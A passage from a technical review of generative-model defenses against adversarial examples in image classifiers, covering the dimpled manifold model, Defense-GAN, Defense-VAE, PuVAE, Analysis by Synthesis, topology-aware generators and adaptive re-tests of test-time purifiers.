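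They concede that their decoders sometimes produced images off the true manifold, such as an irregular letter "A", and that most of their on-manifold examples for CelebA were not very realistic. FONTS avoids these artefacts, but the class of an image can still be unclear because letters can be rotated by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side can look like an I with serifs.

Song and colleagues' human labels are better evidence that the class stayed the same, though it did not always do so. In the tests against certified defenses, people gave the intended label to 80% to 97% of the generated images for most digits, but to only about half of the 1s. Overall, 11% to 13% of the images did not get the intended label.

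Images that pass the check could still be artefacts. Song and colleagues showed people a generated image next to a real digit, and people picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They must have noticed differences from real digits, so many of these images are probably close to the manifold rather than on it. Images made by PGD, with a budget large enough for similar success rates, were easier to spot, at 88% to 93%.

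However, most of the errors on generated digits seem to be particular to the network under attack. Song and colleagues tested the digits that had fooled one adversarially trained MNIST network and passed the human check on networks with a different design or different training. Three networks without certified defenses classified 93% to 95% of them correctly. If the digits had been badly distorted or ambiguous, these networks would probably have misclassified them too.

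### Do ordinary attacks leave the manifold?

Stutz and colleagues also tested whether ordinary adversarial examples stay on the manifold. They attacked FONTS images with PGD in pixel space, at a budget of 0.3, and found that the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image. The perturbations were therefore nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and an exact projection would have removed them. The result was similar on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image by its 50 nearest neighbours. This is good support for the original idea behind projection, as long as the attacker ignores the defense.

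Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, try to explain why attacks move images away from the manifold. They suggest that a network's decision boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold, in a phase they call clinging. It then slowly forms shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other, where "above" and "below" are directions perpendicular to the manifold. Training data do not constrain the network in these directions, so its confidence can change steeply along them, and a shallow dimple is enough to put an image on the correct side. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a very small step away from the manifold.

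The model also offers an explanation for a surprising 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong classes that the attack had aimed for, and it still classified many normal test images correctly. According to Shamir and colleagues, the attack moves each image across the boundary, so a new network that fits the moved images with their wrong labels ends up with nearly the same dimples as the first network.

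Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in two and three dimensions. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. They also used autoencoders to approximate the manifold around individual images and split PGD perturbations into parts along and perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the classifier's prediction, while the part along the manifold had almost no effect.

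An attack restricted entirely to the manifold needed much larger changes than an unrestricted one, and these changes were meaningful to a person. For example, one attack turned a plane into a bird by changing its colour and shortening its wings. An attack restricted to directions perpendicular to the manifold needed only slightly larger changes than an unrestricted one.

The manifold's low dimension weakens this evidence. A typical autoencoder's manifold has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the image space, so even a random perturbation has only 10% to 32% of its length along the manifold. Restricting an attack to a random subspace of that dimension would also make it need changes 3 to 10 times larger. We should therefore expect nearly perpendicular perturbations even if the boundary does not lie close to the manifold. The same applies to the measurements by Stutz and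 colleagues. A fair test would compare the manifold with a random subspace of the same dimension.

Fawzi and colleagues' measurements allow a rough version of this comparison, which is not in either paper. Their generators turn 100 latent numbers into images with 3,072 pixel values. If a classifier were nearly linear and its weights pointed in a random direction, the nearest image it assigns to a different class would be about √(3072/100), or 5.5, times as far away within the generator's range as in the full pixel space.

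The ratios for the two ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 were 21 and 30, so these classifiers were unusually sensitive to changes that leave the generator's range, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. The ratios for the two ResNets on SVHN were only 2.8 and 2.2, which goes against the model. All four ratios may be too high, since a search within the generator's range can miss the nearest image that the classifier labels differently.

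The effects of adversarial training fit the dimpled manifold model better. Shamir and colleagues argue that this training deepens the dimples, which should increase the distance to errors off the manifold and hardly affect errors on it. In Fawzi's table, adversarial training made the distance to the nearest image classified differently ten times larger when any image was allowed, but only 1.4 times larger when the image had to be within the generator's range.

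Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 dimension counts for CIFAR-10 support one part of Shamir and colleagues' account, that the network assigns vast regions of unnatural images to each class. But the counts don't show that the decision boundary stays close to the manifold or forms dimples.

The dimpled manifold model explains why the nearest errors lie off the manifold, but not why there are also errors on it. Gilmer and colleagues' attack on the spheres never used the one direction perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if two classifiers seldom disagree on generated images, the same small perturbations can change both classifiers' answers, but this result again depends on a smooth generator.

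### Training on and off the manifold

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, since they are images that could have appeared in the test set. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, the classifiers made fewer test errors and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often. On the spheres, however, on-manifold errors were still easy to find even when the test error was too small to measure. Collecting more data may therefore be a slow way to remove on-manifold errors.

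On-manifold adversarial training searches for the worst change to each training image's latent code, meaning the one that most increases the classifier's loss, and trains the classifier on the resulting images. On FONTS, this improved accuracy on normal test images considerably, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. Training on the worst shifts, rotations and similar changes restored the gain without a generative model. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal test images, and needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match normal training.

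Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested how the two kinds of robustness interact on more varied photographs in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a StyleGAN, a more powerful type of GAN, on about 69,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest match the generator could produce. All the images in the new dataset lie exactly in the generator's range, so that range is the data manifold by construction.

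They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on this dataset and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD. The ordinary attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and the on-manifold attack could change each latent number by up to 0.02. Their dual training used both kinds of attack.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Ordinary attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
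| Ordinary adversarial training | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On-manifold adversarial training | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Dual training | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Each kind of training gave little or no protection against the other kind of attack. Dual training kept most of both benefits, as well as the higher accuracy on normal images. It also helped against attacks the classifiers had not trained on. For example, accuracy under an attack that adds artificial fog was 31.8%, compared with 19.8% after ordinary adversarial training.

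The on-manifold column also shows that a perfect projection would achieve little on this dataset, since the normally trained classifier would still score only 0.3%. Even the classifier trained on such attacks got almost three quarters of the images wrong. Some of these may not be real errors, because a small change to the latent code may change the true class.

Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the original photographs, which the generator could only approximate. Dual training again did nearly as well as ordinary adversarial training against PGD, at 34.6% compared with 37.3%. It did better against fog, at 36.3% compared with 23.3%. These classifiers take images without projecting them first, so the generative model is needed only for training.

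## Would a better generative model repair the defense?

A more accurate generative model would fix several of Defense-GAN's failures. It would reproduce clean images more closely, include styles that the GAN never learned, and perhaps work on CIFAR-10 and larger photographs. An encoder could replace the slow search for a latent code. But the classifier would be unchanged, and it can misclassify images that even a perfect projection would leave unaltered. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued early on, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, that the classifier behind the projection is as vulnerable as before. Lin's normally trained classifier, which failed almost completely under on-manifold attack, supports this.

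Some of the improvements would also help the attacker. Defense-GAN's imprecise search gave it some accidental protection, and the length of the search made gradients hard to compute. A faster, more exact projection would remove both obstacles. Researchers therefore need to attack the repaired system as a whole, which the designers of several successors did not do.

### Images between the classes

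Better training may not be enough to keep the generator on the manifold. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, trace one flaw to topology, the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as its number of separate pieces.

Defense-GAN's latent codes fill a single connected region, and its generator is continuous. Take one code a that produces a 4 and another code b that produces a 9, and move gradually from the first to the second:

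G((1 − t)a + t·b), with t going from 0 to 1

The generated image changes without jumps along the path from a 4 to a 9. If the 4s and 9s form separate sets with a gap between them, the path must pass through images that belong to neither set. If the classifier labels both ends correctly, its label must change somewhere along the path. The generator's range therefore includes images on or right next to a decision boundary. This could explain the ambiguous digits that Chen and colleagues found in Defense-GAN's output.

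Real data contain noise, so Jang and colleagues state their theorem in terms of density. They consider the set of points where the density is at least some threshold λ. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, some threshold λ\* gives a set that contains the whole data manifold but has no connected piece containing two classes. Suppose the manifold has n_X separate components and the latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians. They prove that if n_Z is smaller than n_X, the set for the generated data has a different number of pieces from the set for the real data. It follows that the generator produces some point where the generated density is at least λ\* but the real density is below it. A GAN for digits usually draws its codes from one Gaussian, although there are ten classes.

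As stated, the theorem seems to need a limit on how steep the generator can be. A one-dimensional example, which is not from the paper, shows why. Let the two classes lie at −1 and 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of these data and Φ that of a standard Gaussian. This generator is continuous and turns a single Gaussian into exactly the right distribution:

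G(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(z))

The two sets then agree at every threshold. But the slope of G at z = 0 would have to be more than 10⁸⁵, which no trained network could achieve, so the theorem's conclusion is still reasonable in practice. Even this ideal generator would not repair Defense-GAN. Its range includes the point 0, halfway between the classes, and Defense-GAN looks for the closest output however improbable it is, so it would return an input of 0 unchanged.

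Jang and colleagues tested the idea on points in a plane, arranged as two half-moons, three spirals or two concentric circles. They used Real NVP, a normalizing flow, as the generative model. The "class-ignorant" version had one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. The "class-aware" version had one Gaussian for each class and learned to map each Gaussian to its own class. Plots of the learned densities show bridges between the classes in the class-ignorant version and mostly separate pieces in the class-aware version.

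They then moved points 0.2 away from the manifold, at right angles to it, and projected them back. The table gives the average distance between each projected point and its original position, which would be zero for a perfect projection.

| Dataset | Class-ignorant model | Class-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Two circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

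The class-aware model reduced the error by 71% to 77%. If the paper measures both distances on the same scale, leaving the points where they were would have given an error of 0.2. On that assumption, the class-ignorant projection increased the error on all three datasets. The class-aware projection was slightly better than no projection on two datasets and worse on the spirals.

Some of the gain also came from better starting points, because the class-aware search started on each class's part of the manifold in turn. In another test with equal numbers of starts, the class-aware version still gave decision boundaries closer to those of an ideal projection, but the paper shows this only in plots. Using one Gaussian per class also leaves another mismatch in the circles, because a ring has a hole, unlike the dense part of a Gaussian.

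This paper's argument for projection assumes that the classifier separates the class manifolds perfectly, so that every misclassified point lies off the manifold. The classifiers that Gilmer, Stutz and their colleagues tested did not meet this condition. A topology-aware generator can remove images from the gaps between classes, but it does not correct errors within a class's manifold. *MAD-VAE* (2020), a later defense based on a variational autoencoder (VAE), borrows some methods from an early version of Jang's paper.

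### Replacing the search with an encoder

*Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) computes the latent code in a single pass, using a VAE trained to turn attacked images into their clean originals. Li and Ji make twelve attacked copies of each training image, using FGSM, RAND+FGSM and Carlini-Wagner with four settings each. Defense-VAE purified 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442 seconds at its recommended settings.

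Against FGSM examples made on a substitute model, Defense-VAE averaged 76.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and Defense-GAN averaged 49.1%. The comparison favours Defense-VAE because it had trained on FGSM examples with similar perturbation budgets, while Defense-GAN had trained only on clean images. Like APE-GAN, Defense-VAE also depended on which attacks it had trained on. When Li and Ji left Carlini-Wagner out of the training set, accuracy against that attack fell from 74–87% to 31–44%, even with a classifier retrained on the VAE's output. Adding DeepFool, which makes similar perturbations, brought it back to 72–85%.

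PuVAE, from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, trains on clean images and gives the class label to both the encoder and the decoder. At test time it works like this:

1. Run the input through the VAE ten times, once with each class label.
2. Measure how far each of the ten outputs is from the input.
3. Pass the closest output to the classifier.

This took 0.11 seconds for 128 MNIST images, about 130 times faster than Defense-GAN. Training also rewards outputs that a fixed classifier assigns to the given label, and the weight on this term is 1,000 times the weight on reconstruction. The decoder therefore tends to produce a typical image of whichever class it is given. Choosing the closest output then amounts to choosing a class, so the classifier contributes little to the decision.

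PuVAE's accuracy was 81% to 93% on MNIST and 45% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST, but Hwang and colleagues created their adversarial examples from the classifier alone. Li and Ji don't report an attack through Defense-VAE either. On Fashion-MNIST, classifier A with Defense-VAE kept 86.9% accuracy under "white-box" FGSM, but 77.0% and 83.7% under FGSM from the two substitute models. It is a familiar warning sign that the substitutes' attacks did more damage, since the white-box attack was much stronger than theirs when there was no defense.

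An encoder also makes it easier to attack the whole defense. Defense-VAE is an ordinary network with a little randomness, so an attacker can backpropagate through the VAE and classifier together and average the gradients over the random draws. For PuVAE, the attacker can differentiate through whichever of the ten outputs is currently closest to the input. Attacks of this kind reduced the guided denoiser to 0% accuracy, and nothing in the design of these VAEs suggests they would do much better.

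On CIFAR-10, the encoders did badly even against attackers who ignored them. Hwang and colleagues used a budget of 0.06 for the FGSM attacks. PuVAE's accuracy was between 32% and 36% across four attacks, although the undefended classifiers scored 80% and 82% on clean images. The narrow range suggests that poor reconstruction limited accuracy more than the perturbations did. Li and Ji used an FGSM budget of 0.3, which changes each pixel value by about 76 levels out of 255. Across their white-box tests, Defense-VAE averaged 44.3% accuracy and Defense-GAN averaged 41.0%. Neither paper reports accuracy on clean images passed through the VAE, which would show how much of the loss comes from the VAE itself.

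In *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, Luo and Pfister (2018) purify an image patch by patch, so the same VAE works on images of any size. Against moderate to severe attacks, their system beat or nearly matched JPEG compression at its best quality setting. JPEG doesn't use a learned model of images, so such a close result is weak evidence that the VAE's learned model helped.

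An invertible generator can compute the code for any image exactly, without a search. But a normalizing flow such as Real NVP has as many latent numbers as the image has values, so it can reproduce the attacked image exactly, perturbation included, and projecting by distance alone would change nothing. The defense also has to favor probable codes, which makes it rely on the model's likelihood, and that is often higher for simple images than for natural ones. A GAN trained together with an encoder avoids this problem by keeping a small latent space, but it has the same weakness to on-manifold attacks as Defense-GAN.

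### Using the generative model as the classifier

Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which Chen and colleagues attacked along with Defense-GAN, is the defense that Schott and colleagues propose. Its VAE for each class y estimates p(x | y), the probability density of an image x within that class, and ABS then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

VAEs cannot compute p(x | y) exactly, so ABS uses a lower bound on its logarithm. Apart from constants, the score for class y is:

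max over z of: −‖G_y(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − (penalty for unusual codes)

G_y is the decoder for class y, and σ sets how much a poor reconstruction counts. ABS tries 8,000 random codes for each class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Schott and colleagues use encoders only in training, because an encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool. Defense-VAE and PuVAE run an encoder on test inputs to save time.

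This design limits what a small perturbation can do. Ignore the penalty, and let d_y be the distance from x to the closest image that the true class's decoder can produce, and d_c the distance for the nearest wrong class. A perturbation of length ε can increase d_y by at most ε and reduce d_c by at most ε. The answer therefore cannot change as long as:

ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2

With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculate an average guaranteed L2 distance of 0.69 on MNIST, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. The calculation assumes that the search finds the best code, which they believe it nearly always does on MNIST.

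They ran many attacks on each model, including one that moves the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. In the table, an image counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

| Model (MNIST) | Clean | L2, ε = 1.5 | L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | L0, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
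| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS was the most robust model under L2, and the smallest changes that fooled it often made the digit look to people as if it were halfway between two classes. Its weakness under L-infinity is less surprising given that changing every pixel by 0.3 produces a change with an L2 length of 8.4. Rounding the pixels fixed this weakness, but rounding alone also raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so much of that gain did not come from generative modelling. Rounding also halved ABS's accuracy under L2.

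Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS prevents an attacker from computing ordinary gradients, which might have made it look stronger than it is. It has still held up better than most of the defenses here. Chen and colleagues judged it about as protective as adversarial training, even under their stronger attack.

ABS works far less well on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unattacked test images correctly. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) left ABS out of a comparison of CIFAR-10 models for this reason and used a hybrid model trained for both classification and generation. The guarantee above suggests why scaling is hard. If the decoders reproduce photographs poorly, d_y is almost as large as d_c and the guaranteed distance is close to zero. A better generative model would help ABS directly, because its robustness depends on the gap between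 d_y and d_c. The model would also need to be efficient, since ABS runs a separate search for every class.

### Does optimising at test time add robustness?

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defenses that do extra iterative computation for each test image. Defense-GAN was not among them, but it is the same kind of defense. Seven of the nine are purifiers, which change the input before classification, and the other two adjust the network's internal computation. The table covers the seven purifiers on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same classifier without a purifier. Cost is the running time as a multiple of that classifier's.

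| What the purifier tries to improve | Cost | Claimed | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under a score-based generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Agreement between two altered copies of the image | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| A discriminator's rating of the image as clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| The same, with a different discriminator (AID-purifier) | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
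| Fit to a learned contrastive measure | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Classifier's loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

None of the purifiers improved a classifier that adversarial training had already made robust, and three made it worse. AID-purifier did raise accuracy on SVHN from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues obtained over 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

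The purifier in the first row, by Yoon and colleagues, is the closest to the defenses in this report because it uses a generative model trained separately from the classifier. It adds random noise to an image and then moves the image in the direction in which it estimates the density rises. It scored 33.7%, a real improvement over an undefended classifier, but the robust classifiers in the last column scored between 49.3% and 66.6% without any purifier and with a small fraction of the computation.

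The original test of Yoon's purifier used BPDA with EOT. Croce and colleagues noticed that every step of the purifier is differentiable, so BPDA's identity approximation was unnecessary. They used the actual gradient, averaged over 200 random draws at each of ten attack steps. For the purifier in the second row, they kept the approximation but averaged the gradients from all the intermediate images, which pushed the whole sequence of images towards the wrong class.

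They also found a flaw in how several teams had used AutoAttack. By default, this program returns the original image when its attack fails, so a team that built attacks on a robust classifier and passed them to the purified system was testing mostly clean images. One of the two defenses that adjust the network had an accuracy of 60.9% against AutoAttack's output. Against the most damaging perturbations found, including those that had not fooled the original classifier, its accuracy was 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the classifier scored on its own.

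Croce and colleagues still consider test-time optimisation promising, partly because extra computation by the defender might force the attacker to do even more. They recommend reporting any gain in robustness together with the extra computation it requires. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes models that optimise during inference because its standard attacks cannot test them reliably, so Defense-GAN does not qualify.

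### Newer purifiers and present use

Diffusion purifiers project inputs differently. They add noise to cover the perturbation, then remove the noise to produce a plausible image near the input, rather than the closest image in a generator's range. DiffPure's high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that this solves much of the reconstruction problem. But estimates of its robustness have fallen as attacks improved, as have those for Yoon's related method.

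Some recent purifiers that don't use diffusion have also faced adaptive attacks. The attacks defeated TopoReformer and the versions of FlowPure trained on attacks. Dou and colleagues report strong results for AMRM-Pure, whose best versions depend on the classifier.

Researchers still used Defense-GAN as a standard of comparison after Athalye's attack defeated it. Li and Ji called it state of the art ten months after the attack, and Hwang and colleagues did so three months later. Neither paper cites the attack. Li and Ji also copied most of their accuracy figures for Defense-GAN from its original publication. Those figures come from attacks that did not target the whole system, so a new purifier that beats them has outperformed Defense-GAN only against such attacks.
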